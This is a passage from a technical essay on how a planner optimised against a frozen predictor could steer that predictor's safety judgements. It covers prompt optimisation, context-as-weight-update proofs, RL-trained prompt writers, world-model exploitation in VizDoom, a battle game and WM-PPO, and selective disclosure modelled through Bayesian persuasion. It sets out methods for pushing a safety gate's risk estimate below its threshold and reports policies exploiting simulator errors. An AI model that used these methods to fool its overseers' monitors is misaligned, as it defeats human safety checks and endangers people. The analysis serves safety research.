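Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the random targets that the search reached, the prompt length needed hardly depended on the token's initial probability.

The percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. But the search had advantages that a planner would lack. It could use meaningless strings, it optimised a new prompt for every passage, and for prompts of four tokens or more it used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. A planner that can only query the model and has to write plausible questions would find fewer of these prompts.

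The planner also needs a far smaller change than making an unlikely word the most likely one. It only has to lower the predicted chance of injury from 7% to below 5%. The experiments didn't measure this kind of control, and Bhargava and colleagues list as an open problem how closely a prompt can bring a model's whole output distribution to a chosen one.

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, review work connecting control theory and language models and find it fragmented, with no unified framework. They distinguish three ways to control a language model from outside: optimising its input, editing its weights and intervening on its internal activations. A policy that can only query a frozen predictor is limited to optimising the input.

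### A context as a temporary change of weights

Adding a context can have exactly the same effect on a layer's output as changing its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove this for the feed-forward layer that follows attention. Let $W$ be that layer's first weight matrix. With the context present, the layer computes $W(a+d)$. To get the same result from $a$ alone, the weights would have to change by some $\Delta W$ with

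$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + d), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Delta W\,a = W d.$$

If $a$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W d)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $Wd$, because $a^{\top}a = |a|^2$. Every column of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $Wd$, so the matrix has rank one. Of all the matrices that meet the condition, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also doesn't change the layer's response to any vector perpendicular to $a$. A LoRA adapter also adds a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix, but its rank is usually higher than one.

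For a small example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Let the attention output be $a = (1,0)$ without the context and $a + d = (1,1)$ with it. Then $d = (0,1)$, $|a|^2 = 1$, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

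The patched layer without the context gives the same output as the original layer with it.

The patch works only for this query. Suppose a second question, under the same context, has an attention output of $(0,1)$ without the context and $(1,1)$ with it. The patched matrix above leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, so it captures none of the context's effect. The second question needs a different patch, with its single 1 in the top right corner. In a real model the patch differs from token to token. It also disappears when the context is removed, because $d$ is then zero, so a policy can't use a prompt to permanently change the predictor's weights.

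The first proof covered a simplified transformer. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend it to every token position and every block of layers. They also include the skip connections and normalisation that real transformers have, which requires a second patch, applied to the layer's final constant terms. They tested the result only on a five-layer model trained for linear regression.

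Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, cover the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon, Mistral and other current models. Their method changes the weights one block at a time, so that each block's output without the context matches its output with the context. Once the first block matches, the second receives the same input as it would with the context, and so on up to the last. They tested this on Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. The patched model received new weights for each token instead of the prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, it chose the same tokens as the prompted model. In 16-bit arithmetic, it matched 87.5% of them, and a numerically more stable patch raised this to 100%.

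The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't measure how far a prompt can move an answer. It holds for irrelevant text, and even for a model with random weights. The model never computes $\Delta W$, and Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the patches for a growing context as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written that way.

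Their experiments on small models are better evidence that prompting can resemble training. They gave a transformer worked examples of a regression problem in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned its weights on the same examples. The error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the implicit patches pointed in nearly the same direction as the fine-tuning updates. In a single-layer model, they also fitted one fixed patch to up to 100 queries, and it nearly reproduced the context's effect on new queries. On these toy problems, a context has roughly the effect of a small amount of training, but only while it remains in the input.

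### Policies that learn to write prompts

Bhargava and colleagues searched for each prompt separately and left open how well one language model could learn to control another. Several groups have trained policies to do this.

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early example, trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for a frozen text classifier. The network learned from 16 labelled examples per class. Its five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven datasets, against 68.6% for prompts written by people. Many of the best prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which made a model rewrite sentences with a different sentiment. When the researchers restricted the network to fluent prompts, the rewritten sentences kept much less of the original content. The gibberish prompts often worked on other models too, including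 models of a different type.

Newer prompt writers are themselves capable language models and produce readable instructions. *RLPE* has the clearest training loop. The policy is a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, and the frozen model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One round runs as follows:

1. The frozen model answers a set of questions with a plain prompt, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
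2. The policy receives ten of these questions with the answers and marks, and writes eight candidate prompts.
3. The frozen model answers the same ten questions again under each candidate.
4. Each candidate earns the share of answers that are now correct. A badly formatted candidate earns −0.1.
5. GRPO reinforces the candidates that beat the average of the eight.

Suppose the eight prompts lead to 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 7 correct answers. The average is 4, so training reinforces the last two, changing only the policy's adapter. Each training step uses 32 such groups, so 50 steps produce 12,800 prompts.

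On a collection of puzzles called Enigmata, the trained policy's prompts raised the frozen model's accuracy from about 35% to 52%. Prompts from the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 45% and 41%. The policy's prompts also worked better than both models' prompts on a set of hard reasoning problems. On block-stacking plans, the policy's prompts raised accuracy from about 5% to 47%, but Claude Opus 5's prompts raised it to 58%.

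Sayana and colleagues add a memory to a similar loop. The memory stores earlier successful prompts and written critiques of the answers they produced, and the policy reads a sample of these before writing the next prompt. On two reasoning tasks, this roughly halved the number of training steps and slightly improved the final results. Without the memory, their policy raised the frozen model's success rate at simulated retail customer service from 74% to 91%.

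For tax calculations in *How to Train Your Advisor*, the frozen model makes a first attempt, the policy comments on it, and the frozen model revises. Advice from the untrained policy lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. Training the policy raised accuracy to 76.8%.

Training against a frontier model is expensive, so these groups also tested whether a policy trained with one frozen model could steer another. The table gives the average gain over the same model without the policy.

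| Source and task | Trained with | Gain | Then used with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLPE*, puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| | | | GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| | | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| | | | GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| | | | Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |
| Sayana and colleagues, bracket sequences | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +28.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +7.5 |
| | | | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +5.0 |
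| *How to Train Your Advisor*, taxes | GPT-4.1 mini | +12.0 | GPT-5.2 | +18.4 |
| *How to Train Your Advisor*, translation from Kalamang | GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | GPT-5 | +1.6 |

The translation scores measure similarity to a reference text, and the other scores are in percentage points of accuracy. Transfer worked well within the gpt-oss family and from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.2, but poorly or not at all in several other cases. The tax test had only 25 problems and the bracket test fewer than 50, so the exact sizes of those gains are uncertain. The best of ten puzzle prompts raised GPT-5 nano's score by 8.5 points, but that figure is inflated because the prompt was chosen by its test score.

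### What the prompt writers were rewarded for

In most of these experiments, the policy earned reward only when the frozen model succeeded at its task. A program checked the puzzle answers, the tax figures had to match the correct ones, and the customer-service agent had to leave the shop's database in the right state. Many of the prompts the policies found under these rewards are good advice. For example, one bracket task asks for the first mistake in a given line of reasoning, and Sayana and colleagues' policy learned to tell the frozen model to distrust that reasoning and work through the brackets itself.

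Even a reward for correct answers can favour instructions that would be bad for a predictor. During training, the RLPE policy wrote a prompt that forbade the frozen model to guess or to use words such as "probably", "likely" and "maybe", and told it to assume that every problem has a solution. This may help with puzzles, where the reward counts right answers and doesn't penalise sounding certain. A predictor that should return calibrated probabilities would need the opposite instruction. This is only one prompt, and the experiment didn't measure the frozen model's calibration.

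In some of the advisor experiments, the reward depended on users' preferences rather than on truth. The policy had to get GPT-4o mini to write film and book reviews for five named users, each with a hidden preference for length or reading level. The policy learned these preferences from the reward alone. Early in training, its advice included made-up preferences, but by the end the reviews scored 0.94 out of 1 for length and matched the preferred reading level 99.6% of the time. This was better than listing every user's preference in the prompt. Training for review length didn't lower the system's accuracy on mathematics problems.

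A planner could use the same loop but change the reward in step 4 from the share of answers that are correct to the share of restarts that the predictor's answers allow. None of these experiments tried this, but it would probably produce convenient predictions, because GRPO uses only the number it receives, whatever that number measures. The advisor experiments also show that the loop can learn a user's taste as well as a correct procedure. Deng and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded for the probability of the right label may find prompts that make one label very likely for any input. They designed their reward to prevent this, but didn't measure how often it would otherwise happen.

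The main reason to doubt that a prompt could produce a falsely low risk estimate is that it would have to move the model against the evidence in the question, which a prompt that helps a model solve a puzzle doesn't have to do. A good predictor might be much harder to move in this way. The policies that learned to fool judges did push a fixed model towards wrong predictions, but they had more freedom than a planner that can only choose how a question is worded.

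### Where prompting runs out

A prompt of limited length can't produce every output. Bhargava and colleagues prove a bound for a single attention layer. Suppose the controller wants the output at some token to be $y^*$, and the layer's output without a prompt is $a$. Let $a_\perp$ be the part of $a$ at right angles to $y^*$. The prompt has to cancel this part completely. Before the layer converts its scores into shares, let the text's own tokens have a total attention of $g$, and let each prompt token have at most $E$. Let $V$ be the greatest length of the vector that a prompt token can contribute. Then $k$ prompt tokens can cancel at most $kEV$, while the text contributes $g\,|a_\perp|$. The output $y^*$ is therefore out of reach if

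$$|a_\perp| > \frac{k\,E\,V}{g}.$$

With $E = 2$, $V = 1$, $g = 20$ and $|a_\perp| = 0.5$, the right-hand side is $0.1k$, so no prompt of fewer than five tokens can work. A longer fixed text usually raises $g$, which makes it harder for a prompt to work. But the bound loosens in proportion to the prompt's length, so it would hardly restrict a planner that can write a thousand tokens. $E$ also grows exponentially with the size of the vectors, which can make the bound very loose. The bound isn't a guarantee for a whole model, because the proof covers one layer and extending it to complete transformer blocks is an open problem.

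The formula for $a + d$ implies another limit on a single attention layer. A prompt in front of the question can take attention away from the question as a whole, but it can't change how the remaining attention is divided among the question's tokens. If "reduced coolant flow" gets twice as much attention as "reactor 2" without the prompt, it also gets twice as much with the prompt. This holds as long as the prompt doesn't change the question's vectors. After the first layer it usually has changed them, so a deep model can get around the limit.

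Experiments show more practical limits. *How to Train Your Advisor* reports no significant gain from advice on a standard set of mathematics problems, which it attributes to the policy having nothing to teach the frozen model there. The RLPE team removed up to half of the training questions in some benchmarks because better prompts did not make the frozen model more likely to answer them correctly. Having the trained policy revise its own prompts then added less than three points.

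Changing the weights is still more powerful where possible. For translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, training a 7-billion-weight model directly raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Freezing that model's weights and training a smaller model to advise it raised the score to 39.0, which is about 70% of the gain from direct training.

Most of these practical limits concern abilities that the frozen model lacks. They offer little protection against a planner steering the predictor toward a lower estimate, because the predictor already has the ability to return 4% instead of 7%.

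## Policies trained against a frozen world model

A planner that chooses among actions, rather than among wordings of one question, usually uses a world model as its predictor. Its search can find real improvements as well as the predictor's errors, but it can also reach situations that the predictor's training data did not cover.

Training a policy against a world model repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes one or more actions in the current situation.
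2. The world model predicts what each action would lead to.
3. A reward rule or a critic scores each predicted result. A critic is a network that estimates how much reward the policy will earn from a given situation onward.
4. Training makes the actions with higher scores more likely.

At the chemical plant, the planner might propose five heater settings. The world model would predict the next hour's temperatures and pressures for each, and training would favour the setting with the best predicted output.

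Many systems look further ahead by treating each predicted situation as the next starting point. If $f_\phi$ is the world model and $\hat{s}_t$ the imagined situation at step $t$, then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\phi(\hat{s}_t, a_t).$$

After the first step, the model's input includes its own previous output, so an early error carries into every later input. The policy chooses $a_t$ directly and influences $\hat{s}_t$ through its earlier actions.

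### When the model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition of what can go wrong. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in reality and $J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$ the reward it earns in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') < J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

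A planner trained in the model would prefer $\pi'$ to $\pi$ and do worse at the plant. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the available policies include all small variations on some policy, unless the model ranks every policy in its true order or all policies score the same in the model or in reality. This holds even if the planner is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

The proof covers only finite sets of situations and actions, and the two policies may differ by a negligible amount. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead a planner can look before the model and reality can disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

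$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest gap between the model's probability and the real probability of any next event, across all situations and actions. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the horizon is 11 steps. Reducing $\delta$ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

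Because $\delta$ is a worst case, it can be large even when the model is accurate on average. For example, a model of the plant may be right about every common heater setting but badly wrong about one rare setting, and training may lead the planner to that setting. The theorem doesn't show how often training leads planners to such errors, so experiments are needed to measure it.

### The fireballs that never formed

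*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known experiment, which used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The player stands in a room while monsters on the far side shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to use those numbers and the player's move to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 weights entirely inside the predicted game. They tried many variants of those weights and built on the ones that kept the player alive longest.

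In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some imagined games. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. No such trick exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller reached situations unlike those in the training data, where the model was wrong. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

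In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. They distinguish systems that game a reward from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. The fireball trick is the second kind, because survival time was a sensible reward and the fault was in the simulated physics.

The world model outputs a probability distribution for the next picture and samples from it. A temperature setting controls how random the samples are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

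| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly reached the maximum score in the model but did no better than random moves in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the game was harder in the model than in reality, and the controller scored highest in the real game. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much left little for the controller to learn.

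The most striking row, at a temperature of 0.10, is weak evidence of steering. The imagined monsters never shot a fireball whatever the controller did, so any policy would have scored well without seeking out the model's errors. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because they depended on how the controller moved, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often fireballs vanished.

### A policy that learned not to fight

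Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tracked this kind of exploitation more closely in a policy trained inside a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The imagined games lasted 1,400 time steps, whereas rollouts in similar systems usually last 15 to 20. Kieto used real games to collect data for the world model and to test the policy, but not to provide reward for training the policy.

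In two runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During one such collapse, Kieto compared real wins with measurements from inside the model, including imagined reward and imagined deaths. None had a correlation with real wins above 0.37 in absolute value. Real kills and real deaths fell along with real wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82) because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Avoiding fights looked good in imagination because the model gave too much reward for safely gathering experience and the policy lost reward for each death.

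This is overoptimisation against a simulator instead of a reward model. The policy collapsed even though the world model was not frozen and kept learning from the policy's latest games.

Kieto also compared two frozen models, an older one that had never trained on the later policy's games and a newer one that had. On its own training data, the older model predicted the right number of tower falls, a key event in the game. On the final policy's games, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and after 200 steps its errors in the heroes' health were larger than if it had predicted no change. The newer model predicted 1.16 times the real number of tower falls. Starting from a policy that won 53% of real games, Kieto trained two new policies against each frozen model. Their win rates ended at 49.0% with the older model and 58.2% with the newer one.

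A policy can therefore still learn from a frozen model if the model's data cover the situations the policy reaches. But there were only two training runs per model, and data covering the policy's games didn't remove every error. The newer model predicted only 42% as many hero deaths as occurred, and the final policy lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto suggests that policies inherit such weaknesses from their models, but notes that an earlier policy played in much the same way.

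### Comparing actions the policy did not take

The VizDoom and battle-game policies received all their training reward inside a model. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps real success as the main reward and uses a world model for extra feedback. Its method, WM-PPO, extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The policy, the critic and the world model are separate adapters on one frozen language model with 4 billion weights.

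They tested it in two text environments. ALFWorld has household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. ScienceWorld has elementary science tasks, which the agent carries out by typing free-text commands. In both, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it finishes the task within 40 actions and 0 otherwise.

At each step of a main episode, the policy writes four responses, and the environment carries out the action in the first. The world model predicts the text that each distinct action would produce, and the critic estimates the chance of success from that point. This estimate is the action's value, unless the predicted text reports that the task has ended, in which case the value is 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then favours the responses with the highest-valued action. In the full method, the average value of the four responses is also a training target for the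 critic.

For example, one ScienceWorld task was to make orange paint and then "focus" on it, a command that commits the agent to an answer. The bowl held red and yellow paint. Three of the policy's four responses proposed mixing them, and one proposed focusing on orange paint, which did not exist yet. The world model correctly predicted that mixing would work and that the simulator would reject the focus command. The critic scored mixing 0.153 higher than focusing, so each mixing response received a training signal of +¼ and the focus response −¾, all multiplied by a reliability weight.

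Predictions of this kind help the policy choose. In a test on ALFWorld with the policy held fixed, a majority vote among the four candidates succeeded in 56.9% of games. Picking the candidate with the highest predicted value raised this to 66.4%, and using the real next observations instead of predicted ones raised it to 70.4%. In the main comparison, with a similar number of real steps, WM-PPO reached 52.9% on ScienceWorld, against 39.3% for plain PPO, and 87.5% on ALFWorld, against 63.5%.

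### The gate on the world model's advice

A gate sets the reliability weight by checking earlier predictions against real outcomes. After each main episode, the policy returns to a randomly chosen step, tries a different action and continues to the end. It does this three times per task. Each time, the gate gets two actions from the same situation, each with a predicted value and a real result.

The gate sorts these pairs into three bins by the difference between the two predicted values. For each bin, it calculates the average gain from following the prediction. A pair counts +1 if the preferred action succeeded and the other failed, −1 if it was the other way round, and 0 if both had the same result. With $n$ pairs from the last four rounds and an average gain of $g$, the weight is

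$$w = \frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05}, \quad\text{limited to the range from 0 to 1.}$$

A bin with fewer than 20 pairs gets no weight. Suppose a bin holds 60 pairs, and the two results differ in 12 of them. If the prediction was right in 7 and wrong in 5, then $g = 2/60$ and the weight is 0.4. If it was right in 9 and wrong in 3, the formula gives 1.2, which the gate caps at 1. If it was wrong more often than right, the weight is zero and the policy learns only from real results. The factor $n/(n+40)$ shrinks gains estimated from few pairs, much as Smith and Winkler's correction shrinks noisy estimates.

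On ScienceWorld, large differences in predicted value identified the better action far more reliably than small ones. Late in training, the preferred action had the better result in 84% of the top-bin pairs whose results differed, but the preference was little better than chance in the other two bins. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also ran WM-PPO with fixed weights, once per setting. The final success rate was 44.0% with full weight for every bin and 48.6% with full weight for the top bin alone, compared with 54.9% for the matching run with the gate.

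The gate needs a situation the agent can return to exactly. A text game allows this, but operators can't restart a plant twice from the same state with different coolant flows.

### What happened when the world model stayed fixed

WM-PPO normally updates its world model after every round. In one control run, Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained the world model on 10,291 steps from a shared warm-up phase, then froze it while the policy and critic kept learning and the gate kept operating. This run left out the critic's extra training target, so the right comparison is with three runs that also left it out but kept updating the world model.

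On ScienceWorld, the frozen model's predictions became less accurate as the policy trained. It predicted 81% of the observations exactly in the first quarter of training and 68% in the last quarter, while the updated models stayed between 84% and 86%. The frozen model also predicted only about half of the steps that ended an episode, compared with 73% to 75% for the updated models. Late in training, when the real results of two actions differed, the frozen model's top-bin preferences were right in 53% to 64% of cases, and the gate repeatedly shut that bin. In a run with the same random seed, an updated model's top-bin preferences were right in 88% to 93% of cases.

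The policies also behaved differently. The table covers ScienceWorld tasks that require intermediate steps, except for the last column, which gives success on all evaluation tasks. A wrong focus means the agent has committed to the wrong object, which ends the task in failure. In each pair, the first figure is from the start of this phase of training and the second is from the end.

| World model | Runs | Episodes ended by a wrong focus | Commands the simulator rejected | Final success |
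|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | 63.0% → 62.6% | 50.0% → 17.8% | 38.7% |
| Updated, no extra critic target | 3 | 65.9% → 32.5% | 48.5% → 30.5% | 47.2% |
| Updated, full method | 3 | 64.0% → 28.6% | 49.9% → 29.5% | 52.9% |
| None, same branching episodes | 3 | 63.7% → 44.9% | 48.2% → 40.2% | 40.8% |
| None, plain PPO | 3 | 62.1% → 36.2% | 48.1% → 37.5% | 39.3% |

Freezing the world model removed nearly all of its benefit to the policy. The policy's success rate was 38.7%, compared with 44.0% to 48.9% in the three matching runs with an updated model, and was close to the averages without any model. Success still rose from 20.8% at the end of the warm-up, rather than collapsing as it did in the battle game, probably because real results remained the main source of reward and the gate limited the influence of bad predictions.

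### A stale predictor or a policy drawn to its blind spots

There are two plausible explanations for the lost benefit. As the policy improved, it may have reached rooms and objects that were rare in the warm-up data and that the world model predicted poorly. This would mostly have wasted training time. Or training may have drawn the policy towards actions that the model wrongly rated as good, which would have reinforced bad behaviour.

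The policy's mistakes fit the blind-spot explanation better. It had far fewer rejected commands than the policies with no world model and the same branching episodes (17.8% against 40.2%), but far more wrong-focus endings (62.6% against 44.9%). The results should have been similar if the frozen model had merely become useless and the gate had shut it out. The frozen model was good at predicting rejected commands, catching 92% of them even in the last quarter, but poor at predicting endings.

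If the model fails to predict that a wrong focus will end the task, training overestimates the value of that focus. Suppose a wrong focus has a true value of zero and a useful step has a value of 0.3. If the model predicts the ending, the focus scores zero and training favours the useful step. If the model misses it, the critic scores an imagined situation in which the task continues, perhaps at 0.4, and training favours the focus. At the chemical plant, a planner trained this way might learn to avoid settings that trip an alarm, because the model predicts alarms well, but still propose settings that rupture a seal, because the model often misses ruptures.

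The evidence comes from a single run and doesn't prove this. The wrong-focus rate never rose, so the policy only kept an existing habit, which is weaker evidence than if it had learned a new one. Fewer rejected commands may also explain part of the result, since a policy whose commands usually work has more chances to commit to a wrong answer. They can't explain all of it, because the policies with updated models also had fewer rejected commands and still cut their wrong-focus endings by about half.

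Much of the drop in exact predictions could come from a change in which kinds of commands the policy used, rather than from the model becoming stale. At the start, the simulator rejected about half of the commands, and those replies are easy to predict. If the model got 97% of them exactly right, it must have been right on about 65% of the other steps to reach 81% overall. With the same accuracy on each group but only 17.8% of commands rejected, overall accuracy would fall to about 70%, close to the 68% that the study measured. This estimate is rough because the rejection rates cover only some of the tasks.

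A direct test of the blind-spot explanation would score the frozen model on situations reached by policies that never trained against it. If its accuracy fell just as much there, the explanation would lose support. Gao, Zhang and colleagues scored each world model only on situations its own policy reached. They also didn't run a frozen model without the gate, a setup that would have been closer to a planner that trusts its predictor completely.

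Kieto's results suggest that both explanations can be true. Training the model on the policy's own games made it more useful for training policies, even when it was then frozen, which points to staleness. But the earlier policies had collapsed while their model was receiving new data, so fresh data alone doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the model's errors.

Freezing the world model did much less harm on ALFWorld, where it only slowed learning. After 36 rounds, the policy with the frozen model was at 76.3%, against 88.4% for the matching runs with an updated model. By round 55, it had reached 93.4%, against 91.4% for the matching runs. Most ALFWorld chores follow the same routine, its world model had nearly three times as much warm-up data, and no single command there commits the agent to a wrong answer.

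## Choosing which evidence the predictor reads

Many predictors answer from documents found by a search, so a planner can also choose which documents the predictor reads. The prediction can still be badly wrong even if every chosen document is true.

Suppose the plant's planner wants to keep a pump running until the next shutdown, and a frozen predictor estimates whether the pump's seal will last. The archive holds ten independent inspection reports, five in the seal's favour and five against. A report is favourable with probability 2/3 if the seal will last and 1/3 if it will fail, so each favourable report doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them. A predictor that starts from even odds and reads all ten ends where it began, at 50%:

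$$1 \times 2^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 1.$$

If the planner gives the predictor only three of the favourable reports, the odds become $2^3 = 8$ to 1 and the predictor returns 89%. Nobody has altered a report and the predictor's arithmetic is right, but the steering bias is 39 percentage points.

The predictor wrongly treats three chosen reports as if they had been drawn at random. Suppose it instead accounted for the planner looking through ten reports and passing on three favourable ones whenever it finds that many. The three reports would then show only that the archive contains at least three favourable ones. That happens 99.7% of the time for a seal that will last and 70% of the time for one that will fail. The odds that the seal will last would therefore rise to only 1.42 to 1, a probability of 59%.

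The planner could also pick reports that overlap. If all three describe the same inspection, they should count as one and move the estimate to 67%, but a predictor that misses the overlap will still return 89%. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into games between a prosecutor and a court. They had a language model label the strength of each item of evidence and its overlap with other items.

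### What a frozen predictor can know about the selector

If developers train the policy after freezing the predictor, the predictor's weights contain nothing about that policy's selection rule. They may still encode general knowledge about interested parties, since a language model's training text includes many examples of lawyers and advertisers. People adjust for such interests. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on language models' vigilance towards attempts to influence them, cites a finding that people trust scientific research less once they learn it was privately funded.

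Even if a developer gives the predictor a fixed notice that a planner rewarded for running time chose the reports, the right discount depends on how many reports the planner looked through. An estimate of 89% would be correct if the archive held only the three favourable reports. If it held a hundred, the planner could find three favourable ones for almost any seal, so the estimate should stay at about 50%. The selection rule also changes as training continues, so an accurate notice may become outdated.

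Evidence on what language models do by default is indirect. Cheng and colleagues gave several models the Old Bailey evidence in three instalments, starting with either the prosecution's or the defence's strongest items. They didn't tell the models how to update. The models convicted more often on stronger evidence and were partly insensitive to its order. Where the items were roughly independent, the larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with the result of Bayes' rule. But the models had seen all the evidence by the last round, so the test doesn't show whether they would have allowed for missing items.

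Economists have modelled both readers who expect the evidence to be selected and readers who don't. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a reader who averages whatever two opposed parties disclose and makes no allowance for what they held back. By the paper's own account, the evidence suggests that readers make some allowance, but too little. A frozen language model probably does the same, which would put its answer on the seal between 59% and 89%.

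### Persuading a reader who knows the rule

A reader who knows exactly how someone chose the evidence can still be persuaded by it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) and illustrate it with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the correct verdict and so convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and decides how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but has to report the full outcome.

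The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best investigation is less thorough. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60 of the 100 are convicted. The judge has no better option, even knowing how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

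The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's later beliefs must average to the starting belief. If $\tau(\mu)$ is the probability that the judge ends with belief $\mu$, and $\mu_0$ is the starting belief, then

$$\sum_{\mu} \mu\,\tau(\mu) = \mu_0, \qquad\text{here}\quad 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

We can find the best investigation by plotting the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The prosecutor can achieve any point on a straight line between two points of this graph by splitting the judge's beliefs between them. The line from the point at belief 0 to the point at belief 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at the starting belief of 0.3.

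The plant's safety gate has the same structure. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 proposed restarts have a hidden fault that will injure someone, and the gate requires a predicted risk below 5%. With no inspection, the predicted risk is 8% and the gate blocks every restart. With an inspection that finds every fault, the gate would allow 920 restarts, all of them safe. A planner rewarded for restarts would prefer an inspection that misses 60% of the faults, because the gate would then allow 968 restarts, 48 of them dangerous. The predictor would correctly put the risk of each at just under 5%. It is perfectly calibrated and has zero steering bias given the inspection results, but the planner chose which evidence the predictor would read.

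Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, stress that the reader must know the sender's rule, because a signal's meaning comes only from how the sender uses it. If the prosecutor claimed guilt in every case, a judge who knew this would ignore the claim and acquit. Because the judge knows the rule, evidence that raises the judge's belief in guilt in some cases must lower it in others.

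A naive reader has no such protection. Suppose that half of all seals last and that the planner always passes on up to three favourable reports and nothing else. A predictor that takes the reports at face value will give an average estimate of 87%. One that knows the rule, and knows that there are ten reports, will average exactly 50%. It gives 59% when it receives three reports and less than 2% when it receives fewer, since a planner with only two favourable reports in ten must have a very bad seal. The constraint on averages still holds for the naive predictor's own expectations, but those expectations are wrong about where the reports come from. (A test called the Martingale Score uses the same constraint to look for biased updating.)

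Wording can also shift the predictor's initial estimate, before it reads any evidence. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, treat framing as a message that sets the reader's initial belief, possibly in an irrational way. If the planner's wording lowers the initial estimate, the predictor's final estimate will be too low even if the evidence is honest and the predictor updates on it correctly. They prove that when the rule for disclosing evidence is fixed, a slight change in the framed belief can make the sender's payoff jump, as it would at the plant's 5% threshold.

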